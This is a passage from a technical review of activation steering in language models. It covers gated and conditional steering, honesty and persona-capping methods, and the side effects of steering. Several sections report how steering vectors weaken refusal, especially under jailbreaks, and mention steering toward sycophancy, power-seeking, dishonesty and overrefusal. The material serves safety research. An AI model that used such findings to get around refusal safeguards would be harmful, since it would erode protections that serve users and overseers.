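Every layer has its own w and b, so training also produces a depth schedule, which changes with the text. Suppose w = (0.5, 0), b = −1 and d = (0, 1). An activation of (6, 2) gets a coefficient of 2 and becomes (6, 4). An activation of (2, 2) gets 0 and stays the same, and (0, 2) gets −1 and becomes (0, 1). Because the coefficient can change sign, one vector can push in opposite directions within the same answer. In one example, CLAS made the sentiment more positive in one field of a structured record and more negative in another.

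Hsu and colleagues train w and b on prompts paired with the completions they want, such as a programming problem that doesn't ask for C++ and a solution in C++. They start w and b at zero and adjust them to make the completions more probable. Ten pairs per task are enough. They tested CLAS on 11 tasks with 50 prompts each, and the table gives average accuracy with the same steering vectors throughout.

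| Model | Constant | DSAS | CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3% | 49.0% | 58.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8% | 75.4% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1% | 67.7% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4% | 76.6% | 88.0% |

The gains were mostly on complex tasks. Step-by-step maths rose from 42% to 76% and translation from 43% to 65%. Positive sentiment hardly changed, and pompous vocabulary worked slightly better with a constant strength. Tuning took 195 seconds per task in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3,910 seconds for a search that finds a constant strength by generating and grading answers.

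DSAS does poorly here: across three kinds of steering vector and four models, it beat constant steering in 5 cases, tied in 1 and lost in 6. Hsu and colleagues point out that its gates are trained to detect a behaviour rather than to steer well, and that a single global coefficient scales all of them. The tests also differ. Every prompt in these 11 tasks calls for steering, so a method gains little by steering less, whereas the toxicity test penalised any method that disturbed the model's behaviour on Wikipedia text and MMLU questions.

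It is less clear that CLAS owes its success to the steering vector. Its update can be rewritten as

h′ = (I + dwᵀ)h + bd

where I is the identity matrix. This is a small trained change to the layer's output, much like a fine-tuned adapter with one direction. With random directions in place of d, CLAS still reached 72.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, more than constant steering with the real vector. Real vectors did better than these random ones by 12 to 22 points, so the direction matters, but a good part of the effect comes from training on completions. The constant method in the table also has to share one coefficient among all layers, so some of the gain may come from setting each layer's average strength.

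### Several gates at once

An operator may want two changes at the same time, such as formal answers in Polish. In October 2026, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, extended CLAS to this case by adding the interventions at every layer:

h′ = h + Σ αₐdₐ, with αₐ = wₐ·h + bₐ for each attribute a

Gurgurov and colleagues first train each gate alone, with a penalty that pulls its coefficients towards the best constant strength. Without the penalty, the gates can shrink to almost nothing. They then continue training all the gates together, with every intervention active, on completions that show all the attributes. This is because a gate trained alone has not received activations that steering for another attribute has already changed in earlier layers. A version that needs less compute keeps one gate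 fixed and trains only the other.

The tests covered 126 pairs of a language and a behaviour in nine models. The score is the harmonic mean of how well the answer meets each requirement and how relevant it is, so one low value lowers it sharply. For example, the harmonic mean of 90% and 30% is 45%.

| Method | Average score for two attributes |
|---|---|
| Constant strength | 49.6% |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8% |
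| Prompting | 72.4% |
| One gate fixed, the other retrained | 78.3% |
| Gates trained together | 82.5% |

When used together, two separately trained gates did worse than a plain instruction. The steering vectors were nearly at right angles, so the problem was mainly their strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, joint training made the two gates much more active at the same places, and the share of places where their coefficients had the same sign fell from 71% to 39%.

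Gurgurov and colleagues also measured general knowledge, averaging four multiple-choice benchmarks over two Llama models. The unsteered models scored 70.7%.

| Attributes steered | Constant strength | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| One | 62.3% | 68.1% |
| Two | 41.6% | 63.9% |
| Three | 39.2% | 61.2% |

Steering two attributes instead of one lowered the score by 20.7 points with constant strength and by 4.2 with gates. The constant version applies the same coefficient at every layer, and a constant vector at one well-chosen layer might do less harm. Even with gates, steering both attributes scored 6.8 points lower than no steering. Some of that loss could come from pushing a model towards another language while it answers questions in English.

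### Acting only beyond a boundary

A gate can also follow a fixed rule. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares uniform steering with two methods that act only on tokens on the wrong side of a decision boundary. For honesty, the researchers train a logistic regression to separate activations from honest and dishonest answers. Its weights give the steering direction, and its bias gives the boundary m. For each token they compute the projection p, the activation's position along the direction, and intervene only if p is below m. One method moves p to a fixed target on the honest side. The other mirrors it across the boundary, which in its basic form gives

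p′ = 2m − p

Suppose m is 0 and the target is 4. The target method moves tokens at −3 and −0.2 to 4, while the mirror method moves them to 3 and 0.2, respectively. Neither method moves a token at 1.

The main tests used Llama-3.3-70B, steered at layer 26 of 80. Honesty is the MASK score. The last column shows how often, on ordinary requests, a judge preferred the steered model's answers over the unsteered model's, so 50% means no loss.

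| Method | MASK honesty | Preferred to unsteered |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 53.6% | 50% |
| Uniform | 77.1% | about 9% |
| Target | 81.2% | about 9% |
| Mirror | 75.5% | about 42% |

All three methods made the model much more honest, but only the mirror method preserved most of the model's general quality. The target method did as much damage as uniform steering, even though it skips tokens on the honest side. This model's activations on ordinary text tend to lie near the boundary or just below it, so the target method moves many harmless tokens a long way, while the mirror method barely moves them. The target method preserved quality better in Qwen3.6-27B, so the damage it does depends on where a model's ordinary activations lie.

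The researchers also steered a copy of the Llama model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Its MASK score rose from 46.2% to 79.4% with the target method and to 74.6% with the mirror method. They had made the vector from the original model, so the honesty direction seems to have survived that fine-tuning.

Activation capping works on the same principle. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) finds a direction that runs from other characters a model can play towards its default assistant persona, and keeps the activation from falling too low along it:

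h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction, with a length of 1, and τ is the threshold. Although the method is called a cap, it sets a lower limit on the projection h·v. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the minimum is −2 and the formula adds 2v, raising the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

Capping helped only when the researchers applied it at several layers at once. They tried bands of layers of different widths and depths, with thresholds at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections in a large set of answers. They scored each combination by how much it reduced harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts, and by its total effect on four benchmarks: IFEval, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. The best settings were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of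 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, both at the 25th percentile. These settings cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on the benchmarks.

The selection added up the results on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. The 25th percentile is also close to the average projection of the model's normal assistant answers, so capping probably alters many ordinary answers slightly. The Llama band starts 30 layers after the layer that worked best for honesty in the same model. The two studies used different directions, operations and tests, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters.

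Thresholds can also fail on new kinds of input. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set on English do not transfer to other languages in Qwen3-32B. If the activations for a model's normal answers in some language fall below the English threshold, the cap will shift them even when nothing is wrong.

### Selecting single dimensions

A gate on a token still lets through the whole vector, including dimensions that have little to do with the behaviour. *GAPS* adds two gates for single dimensions to an existing token-level method such as DSAS:

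h′ = h + α · g(h) · (s ⊙ q(h)) ⊙ v

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and s and q contain only zeros and ones. The separability gate s is fixed in advance. For each dimension, it uses the chance that a random toxic example has a higher value than a random harmless one. A chance of 0.5 means the dimension carries no information. With 700 examples of each kind, the gate keeps a dimension only if this chance is below about 0.39 or above 0.61.

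The posterior gate q changes at every token. It models each dimension's values with one bell curve for toxic text and another for harmless text, and steers the dimension only if its current value is more likely under the toxic curve. If the curves have equal widths, with an average of 2 for toxic text and 0 for harmless text, the gate steers a value of 1.4 but not 0.3.

The table gives the share of toxic continuations at layer 15, with the same-sized limits on perplexity and MMLU as in the DSAS tests.

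| Gates | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| DSAS alone | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS and separability gate | 2.06% | 3.18% |
| DSAS and posterior gate | 1.26% | 1.86% |
| DSAS and both gates | 0.48% | 2.32% |

Most of the gain comes from the posterior gate, which beat the separability gate in 7 of 8 combinations of model, task and token-level method. Gemma's 0.48% is the most favourable case. When the task was to avoid concepts such as footballs and churches, Gemma's score fell to 68% of its original value with DSAS and 53% with GAPS.

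Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, go further with AUSteer, which steers at most 100 dimensions in the whole network. For each dimension, they count the pairs of examples in which the positive one has the higher value. If r⁺ is that share and r⁻ the share in which it has the lower value, the dimension's score is the larger of the two. Counting pairs avoids the problem that activations grow with depth, so AUSteer can rank dimensions from all layers in one list and needs no separate choice of layer. It then scales each chosen dimension by its current value:

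x′ = x + γx, where γ = αr⁺ if r⁺ is larger and −αr⁻ otherwise

With r⁺ = 0.85 and α = 1, the rule changes 2 to 3.7 and −2 to −3.7. The second change moves the value away from the higher values that mark the positive examples, so the rule makes most sense for dimensions that rarely change sign.

In a preliminary test on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 70.52% without steering and 73.70% with the best method that steered a whole attention head. Steering one dimension of that head gave 74.53%, but that dimension was the best of about 32 tested, so its small lead may be luck. In Li and colleagues' tests, steering single dimensions did more damage than steering whole heads, so steering fewer dimensions doesn't guarantee a gentler intervention. The effect also depends heavily on how the operator picks the dimensions and how strongly the method steers each one.

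### What the gates need

These methods add few parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, CLAS adds 4,097 parameters at each of 32 layers, or about 131,000 in total, to a model that has eight billion. GAPS trains no gates of its own and stores six numbers per dimension, though the DSAS probe it builds on needs training.

The data requirements can be a larger burden. DSAS needs 32 control sentences in addition to the two sets that define the behaviour, and CLAS needs written completions, which take more work than labels. Joint gates need completions that show every attribute at once, and a training run for each combination. Covering 9 languages and 14 behaviours takes 126 runs, and each new behaviour adds nine. Gurgurov and colleagues also train the gates separately for each model.

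### Stopping after the first tokens

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) use prefix steering, which has no gate. It starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after one to five tokens. The idea again comes from prompting, which acts only through the initial context but can affect the whole answer.

They prove that, for one attention head and with the other activations held fixed, changing an existing token can reproduce the effect of adding a token to the prompt, provided the head's weights meet certain conditions. They also work out how strongly to steer one token to replace a weaker push on several:

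β = λ · (attention to all the steered tokens) / (attention to the one token)

Here λ is the original strength and β the new one. If a later token gives weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1 to four steered tokens, steering only the first requires twice the strength. In OLMo 3 7B, this value gave the closest match among those tested, but matching the attention output doesn't guarantee the same behaviour.

Zhu and Zhu tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on safety, sentiment, politeness and formatting the final answer to a maths problem, either in a box or as plain text. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering throughout generation, with better accuracy on MMLU-Pro and the maths problems. Steering one token generally preserved more ability, while steering five gave more control. Schedules that gradually reduce the strength, and two methods that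 adapt it, sometimes gave more control but did not consistently improve both control and ability. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control on safety and on plain-text answers, which go against the models' apparent habit of boxing them.

Refusal may be an easy behavior to induce with brief steering. In one example, the model's first word after steering was "Sorry", and the rest of the refusal followed. The formatting tasks are stronger evidence that brief steering has a lasting effect, because the final answer comes only after the reasoning, long after steering has stopped. It's unclear whether the effect persists in the model's activations or through the words it has already written. A task that needs control at several stages may require longer steering.

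## Side effects on behaviour that was not the target

Tests of the capability budgets and gates described so far mostly measured abilities, such as answering exam questions, solving maths problems and writing fluent text. A steered model can keep these abilities and still flatter users more, or help with a crime it would otherwise have refused to discuss. To find such side effects, an experimenter has to list the behaviours that steering should not change and test each one.

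### General, control and robust specificity

Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, use the word specificity for how far an intervention changes only its target. Their main example is overrefusal, where a safety-trained model turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They steer models to answer such requests, then check three things:

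- **General specificity.** The model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities, measured with perplexity, MMLU and GSM8K.
- **Control specificity.** Behaviour close to the target stays the same. Here, the model should still refuse to explain how to make a bomb.
- **Robust specificity.** That neighbouring behaviour also survives a change in the prompts. The model should still refuse a harmful request that comes with a jailbreak, text written to get around refusal.

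They compared five methods on four models. Four of the methods add a vector, computed as a mean difference or trained in one of three ways. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, finds a direction for false refusal, takes out the part it shares with true refusal, and removes the remaining direction from the activations. To protect true refusal in the other four methods, they included harmful requests in the training examples, with refusals as the desired answers.

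The table averages the published results over the five methods. The safety scores come from a classifier that detects harmful content, and 100% is the safest.

| Model | Harmless but alarming requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 91% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 92% | 88% → 88% | 60% → 47% |
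| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 95% | 95% → 90% | 92% → 82% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 76% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 46% |

Across all 20 combinations of model and method, steering lowered safety on plain harmful requests by an average of 1 point and safety under jailbreaks by an average of 16. Safety under jailbreaks fell in every combination. It fell by an average of 14 points with partial orthogonalisation, which was designed to protect true refusal, and by 19 with the mean difference.

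Part of the contrast comes from how Goyal and Daumé III set the steering strength. They chose the coefficient that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with plain harmful ones. This selects for control specificity but does not protect against jailbreaks. They could have added jailbreaks to the search, but they warn that the result might not hold for new kinds of jailbreak.

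They also offer an explanation based on the activations. When they plotted the activations for different kinds of request in two dimensions, harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region will therefore affect both jailbreak requests and harmless ones.

The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the aim was to make models answer from a supplied text rather than from memory. Suppose the question is who won the 1994 NCAA basketball championship, and the text names Duke instead of the real winner, Arkansas. Steering should make the model answer "Duke". Control specificity means the model still answers "Arkansas" when there is no text, and robust specificity means it also does so when the text is about a different year's winner. Averaged over models and methods,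 the target behaviour rose by 17 points, accuracy without a text fell by 1, and accuracy with an irrelevant text fell by 18. In Qwen, accuracy with an irrelevant text dropped from 25% to about 4%. Steering seems to have made the models rely on any text, relevant or not.

Steering mostly preserved general abilities. The largest accuracy losses came from a method that trains the vector directly on the desired answers. It cut MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33% in Qwen on the refusal task, and from 55% to 28% in Llama 3.1 8B on the supplied-text task. Each test used 500 questions, so a loss of a few points could go undetected. Gemma scored zero on GSM8K even without steering because it didn't follow the answer format, so its GSM8K score couldn't show a loss.

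### SteeringSafety

Control specificity covers only those behaviours related to the target that the experimenter thought to test. *SteeringSafety*, the benchmark Siu and colleagues used for their layer search, covers a wider range. It combines 17 datasets in seven areas: harmful answers, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. Social behaviour includes flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human traits, and trying to prolong the conversation.

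They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with the five methods and towards the five targets of the layer search, which concern harmful requests, bias and hallucination. After each intervention, they ran the tests for all the other areas too. They summarise the side effects in one number, which they call entanglement:

entanglement = √( average of (steered score − unsteered score)² over the tests outside the target area )

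Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling. If four scores change by +10, −10, 0 and 0 points, their average change is zero but the entanglement is √(200/4), or 7.1. The measure also counts improvements as side effects. This makes sense for political views, where neither direction is better, but it means a high value isn't always bad.

The largest side effects were in social behaviour and in moral and political judgement, regardless of which behaviour was targeted. Entanglement in these areas exceeded 10% in Llama and was around 5% in the other two models, while entanglement in reasoning stayed below 2% in all three. An operator who tests only reasoning would therefore miss the largest side effects.

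Some of the side effects were easy to guess. Steering models to answer harmful requests also made them flatter users more and try harder to prolong conversations. Others were not:

- The same steering greatly increased explicit bias and worsened moral judgement in Llama, but hardly changed either in Qwen.
- With DIM, it made both Llama and Qwen less likely to distort a user's opinion when rewording it, which counts as an improvement in honesty.
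- Steering against contradictions of a given text moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.
- Steering against bias changed how often Gemma and Qwen hallucinated.

The side effects also depend on the method, even when the target and model are the same. PCA and CAA both made Llama invent facts less often, but PCA also made it contradict a given text less often, while CAA made it do so more often. Testing one vector therefore doesn't show what side effects another vector made for the same purpose will have.

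Siu and colleagues also rank the methods by effectiveness divided by entanglement. ACE had the highest ratios for increasing compliance with harmful requests, from 6.0 to 9.4. A method with a weak effect on its target can still have a high ratio if its side effects are very small. LAT's ratios for reducing bias were above 7 in Gemma and Qwen, even though it reduced bias only slightly. Entanglement can't be negative, so a negative ratio means that steering made the target behaviour worse, as ACE did for hallucination in Gemma.

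The benchmark limits answers to 64 tokens, so it can't detect changes that appear only in longer text. On the political questions, steered models often gave answers that matched neither option, so the researchers switched to comparing the probabilities of the two options. This separates a change of view from a failure to answer in the required format, but an operator would want to know about both.

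### What conditional steering changes

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu and colleagues test conditional steering by comparing three versions of each intervention: the standard version, which has a filter that limits disruption; a version without the filter; and a version that replaces the filter with the gate from CAST.

Removing the filter often more than doubled entanglement, and conditional steering reversed much of that increase. For compliance with harmful requests, conditional steering was as effective as unfiltered steering in all three models, and its entanglement was close to the standard level. For hallucination, it was generally more effective than both standard and unfiltered steering, with only slightly more entanglement than standard steering.

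Conditional steering did poorly on bias, probably because the bias questions resemble the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so the gate triggered too often. It also failed to contain the side effects of steering Llama against contradicting a given text. Even with the gate in place, the model complied with more harmful requests, showed much more explicit bias and did worse on moral questions.

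A gate reduces the number of prompts that receive the vector, but it doesn't make the vector more specific. Most side-effect tests use prompts unlike the target, and if the gate stays closed on them, the score shows only that the gate works on those prompts. When the gate opens, the vector may still cause the same side effects as it would without a gate, such as making the model flatter the user in an answer that was right to steer. Detecting this requires measuring the other behaviours on prompts that open the gate.

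### How unrelated vectors weaken refusal

Steering a seemingly unrelated trait can change whether a model refuses a request. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, made CAA vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and a preference for immediate reward. They added the vectors to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and counted how many of 100 harmful requests the models answered, with and without jailbreaks.

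Steering raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50, but typical changes were much smaller. The average change on plain harmful requests was between 1.5 and 4.2 points, depending on the model. With jailbreaks, the average change reached 20.6 points in Qwen 14B. Steering therefore weakened refusal mostly where a jailbreak had already weakened it, a pattern similar to that in the overrefusal experiments.

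The meaning of a trait is a poor predictor of how steering towards it affects compliance with harmful requests. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made models answer more of these requests, which seems natural for a more agreeable model, but so did a vector for self-awareness. A vector for coordinating with other AIs made models answer fewer. Reversing a vector roughly reversed its effect.

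The researchers explain this by geometry. They compute a refusal direction r from the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and measure its cosine similarity with each steering vector. For each vector, they also measure how steeply the success rate changes with the coefficient:

slope = (success rate at 1.5 − success rate at −1.5) / 3

Vectors that pointed towards refusal lowered the success rate, and vectors that pointed away from refusal raised it. With one type of jailbreak, the correlation between similarity and slope was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, and close to zero in the smallest. Each correlation is based on only nine vectors, but the pattern also held for plain requests and for another type of jailbreak, where the smallest model showed it too.

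A correlation this strong suggests that removing the overlap would solve the problem. Li, Fastowski and colleagues tried this by subtracting the part of each vector that lies along r, scaled to a length of 1:

v′ = v − (v·r)r

This typically reduced the change in the success rate by only 15% to 25%. In Qwen 14B, for example, the average change for one type of jailbreak fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The overlap therefore predicts the change well but causes only a small part of it. The researchers suggest that refusal also depends on directions other than r, and that later layers may restore part of what the subtraction removes.

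Steering also changed how often the models refused harmless requests. The self-awareness vector reduced these false refusals in the Qwen models, while a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which overlapped with refusal, increased them sharply. A vector that makes a model look safer on harmful requests may just make it refuse more requests of every kind.

The paper gives weak evidence for its claim that abilities barely changed. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, each of the four Qwen models has the same score, to a tenth of a point, in all six steered settings as without steering. Steering strong enough to change refusal should alter at least a few answers, so the vector may not have been active during that test. On MMLU, the largest change was 12.3 points, in Qwen 7B.

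In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tries to predict the side effects of steering along features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features. Before steering, the method uses statistics about a feature to forecast how consistent the effect will be across contexts and how far it will spread to unrelated features.

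### Removing the cost to refusal

In August 2026, two researchers from the same group published a more effective repair. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, still subtract one direction from the steering vector, but they learn that direction instead of using r. Their method is also called CAST, though it has nothing to do with conditional activation steering. It looks for the direction whose removal best restores refusal of harmful requests, under two constraints:

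- On prompts about the trait, the model's output must stay close to what the original vector produces.
- On harmless prompts, the model must not become more likely to refuse than it is without steering.

Training gives each constraint a weight, which rises when the constraint is violated and falls when it is met with a margin. After removing the learned direction from the steering vector, the method stretches the vector back to its original length. For example, if the steering vector is (3, 4) and the learned direction is (0, 1), removing that direction leaves (3, 0), and stretching this from length 3 to length 5 gives (5, 0).

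They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness in three models, on plain harmful requests and six types of jailbreak, three of which they hadn't used in training. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that succeeded at a coefficient of 1, with the worst combination of trait and type of request in brackets.

| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
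|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The learned repair brought the average below the unsteered level in both Qwen models and within 1 point of it in Llama. It also worked on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. At a coefficient of 1.5, the original vectors raised success rates by up to 47.7 points for one type of jailbreak, while the repaired vectors never raised them by more than 4.6 points.

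The repaired vectors kept an average of 105% of the original steering effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 88% in Qwen2.5-14B and 113% in Llama, as measured by a language model's ratings of open-ended answers. Li and Kasneci take the figures above 100% as a sign that the removed part was working against the trait. The stretching may also explain them, because it makes the rest of the vector longer, as in the example above.

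The repaired vectors raised the rate of false refusals, measured on harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous, by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. Keeping the increase this small required the constraints. For corrigibility in Llama, dropping the constraint on false refusals raised the rate by 13.2 points. Dropping both constraints raised it by 50.4 points and reversed the steering effect, because the model refused nearly everything.

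These results are good evidence that much of the damage to refusal can be separated from the intended effect, at least for the traits tested. However, the repair must be learned for each vector, which takes 90 to 120 minutes on one GPU. When the researchers averaged the directions learned for the three traits and removed the result from a sycophancy vector in Qwen2.5-7B, the rise in successful requests fell only from 10.6 to 4.7 points. The training also protects only refusal, so it does not guarantee that social behaviour or political views stay unchanged. Both studies of refusal steered at one layer per model, chosen for its effect on the traits, so steering at another layer might have done less damage.

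### When an overall score hides the change

Steering can also appear to work while mainly changing behaviour that was not the target. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) compares how steering meant to reduce social stereotypes affects pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and the difference was not visible in aggregate scores.

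Suppose, for example, that a test gives a model 100 sentences to complete and sorts the completions into stereotyped, counter-stereotyped and unrelated. A model gets a higher overall score if it avoids both stereotyped and unrelated completions.

| | Stereotyped | Counter-stereotyped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48 | 32 | 20 |
| Steered | 54 | 36 | 10 |

The overall score can rise because the model produces half as many unrelated completions, even though it produces more stereotyped completions than before. Stereotyped completions still make up 60% of those that are either stereotyped or anti-stereotyped. Reporting the counts of stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and unrelated completions separately would show this.

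The paper's explanation, which is still a hypothesis, is that fine-tuning squeezes activations into fewer directions, so unrelated behaviours overlap more and a steering vector is more likely to affect several of them. If this is correct, results from pretrained models will tend to make steering look more precise than it is in the fine-tuned chat models that people use.

### A short test list

These findings suggest the following checks in addition to ability tests. Each compares the unsteered model with the model steered at the layer, sign and strength the operator plans to use.

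1. **Overlap with refusal.** Before steering, measure the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction. A strongly negative value is a warning, but a value near zero doesn't replace the next test.
2. **Refusal in both directions.** Whatever the target trait, test plain harmful requests, harmful requests with jailbreaks, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.
3. **The target's nearest neighbours.** Write down which similar behaviour should stay the same, and test it on ordinary prompts and on altered ones, such as prompts with irrelevant text added. Keep some types of alteration out of the search for settings.
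4. **Social behaviour and judgement.** Include flattery, attempts to prolong the conversation, and moral and political questions.
5. **Separate counts.** Report intended, opposite, unrelated and invalid answers separately before combining them into a score.
6. **Prompts that open the gate.** For conditional steering, report how often the gate triggers in each test, and measure side effects separately on the prompts that trigger it.

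## How the depth of the intervention changes its side effects

Moving a steering vector to a different layer could reduce its side effects, but the move also changes the vector's size relative to the residual stream and may strengthen or weaken its effect on the target behaviour. Anyone comparing layers therefore has to choose whether to hold constant the raw coefficient, the relative size or the effect on the target behaviour.

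An operator usually wants a certain change in behaviour at the lowest cost, which makes equal target effect the most useful comparison. Suppose that each unit of relative strength η at layer ℓ produces a target effect e(ℓ) and a side effect s(ℓ), and that both grow in proportion to η. Reaching a target effect T then takes η = T/e(ℓ), so

side effect = T · s(ℓ)/e(ℓ)

A layer where steering has large side effects at a given strength can still be the best choice if a much lower strength is enough to produce the intended effect there.

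### Effects on other behaviours

Raj compared layers at equal relative strength. The experiment steered with each of seven CAA vectors at seven fractional depths from 0.25 to 0.75, and measured the change in the other six behaviours. At every layer, the push was 20% as long as the average residual stream there. Four models gave 1,176 measurements of

T(i→j) = B_j (while steering behaviour i) − B_j (unsteered)

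where B_j is the average probability of the answer that shows behaviour j. Ignoring signs, the average change was about 0.036 at a depth of 0.42, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths.

In the three models with 32 layers, a depth of 0.42 corresponds to layer 13. Raj's search for the best steering layer had picked layer 13 in 15 of 21 cases, so steering affected other behaviours most at the same layer where it most affected its target. In Qwen2.5, the search chose layers well past that depth. The published averages pool all four models, so they don't show whether side effects in Qwen2.5 also peak later.

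Layer 13 could still be a good place to steer despite the peak, because Raj didn't hold the target effect constant across layers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strength of 20% moves the target by 0.18 and other behaviours by 0.036 at layer 13, but moves the target by only 0.04 and other behaviours by 0.012 at layer 20. Moving the target by 0.09 would then take a strength of 10% at layer 13, which moves other behaviours by 0.018, or 45% at layer 20, which moves them by 0.027. Raj could check this with 196 more measurements of how much steering each behaviour changes that same behaviour, at each depth in each model.

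Raj's random controls don't cover this comparison either, so adding any vector of that size might change these behaviours more at layer 13 than at other layers, even if the vector doesn't represent a behaviour.

The overlap between two vectors gives a hint about which way steering with one will move the other's behaviour, but almost none about how far. The cosine similarity of two vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the change that one caused in the other's behaviour. This is weak but unlikely to be chance, since none of the other 5,039 ways of assigning the seven behaviour labels gave a correlation as strong. When signs were ignored, the correlation fell to 0.04.

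In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models, each at one layer near the middle, and had a language model score the answers for 67 behaviours. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit more uncertainty, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with clear effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine similarity between two behaviours' steering vectors is the same whichever one is steered, so it can't predict both effects. Overlap with the refusal direction was also a poor guide to changes in refusal in Gemma-3-4B (correlations of 0.01 to 0.24), whereas Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that it was strongly related to jailbreaks.

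The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour it affected. The affected behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in size, while the steered behaviour explained only 5% to 15%. So in a comparison of layers, one could look safe only because the experimenter measured behaviours that steering rarely changes.

### Disturbance per unit of benefit

Billa measured disturbance more generally, as the KL divergence that steering causes in the model's next-token probabilities on 50 unrelated prompts. The efficiency of a layer is then

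efficiency = ΔP / KL

where ΔP is the rise in the target word's probability. The table compares the layer that the Linear Accessibility Profile recommends in Gemma-2-2B with layer 13, the middle of the network. Billa held neither the relative strength nor the target effect equal.

| Task | Recommended layer | ΔP there | Efficiency there | ΔP at layer 13 | Efficiency at layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
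| Sequences | 24 | 0.157 | 1.310 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Word changes | 24 | 0.386 | 0.831 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Analogies | 24 | 0.191 | 0.415 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 0.239 | 0.837 | 0.006 | 0.094 |
| Geography | 25 | 0.003 | 0.279 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The higher ratios at late layers don't necessarily mean less disturbance, because a large benefit also raises the ratio. Dividing ΔP by the efficiency gives the disturbance itself. For arithmetic, this is about 0.29 at layer 23 and 0.06 at layer 13, so steering at the recommended layer disturbed unrelated prompts more than four times as much. The ratio can also be fairly high at a layer where steering hardly works. For geography, it is two thirds as high as for analogies, although the target's probability rose by only 0.003.

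The ratio also changes with steering strength. At low strengths, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength, while the gain in the target's probability is roughly proportional to it. Halving the strength then roughly halves the gain and quarters the divergence, which doubles the gain per unit of divergence. Two layers can therefore have different ratios just because they were tested at different strengths.

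The same rule allows a rough comparison of the two layers at equal target effect. Raising the probability in arithmetic by just 0.006 at layer 23 would take about a fortieth of the push. This would cut the disturbance by a factor of about 1,600, to roughly 0.0002, compared with 0.06 at layer 13. The scaling is crude, but the gap is so wide that layer 23 would very likely still cause less disturbance. For facts with one-word answers, steering at late layers therefore seems to have smaller side effects, because steering at the middle layer disturbs the model but barely raises the target probability.

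Vector length seems to account for much of the disturbance. Across 27 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, length and disturbance had a rank correlation of 0.96. For example, the vector that separates mammals from birds was about half as long as the one that separates Europe from Asia. It caused a sixth as much disturbance but had two thirds as much effect.

### Sensitivity to random pushes

Billa also measured how strongly each layer reacts to pushes that carry no concept. The method adds ten small random vectors ε to the activation h, one at a time, and records how far the output logits f move:

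λ = average of ‖f(h + ε) − f(h)‖ / ‖ε‖

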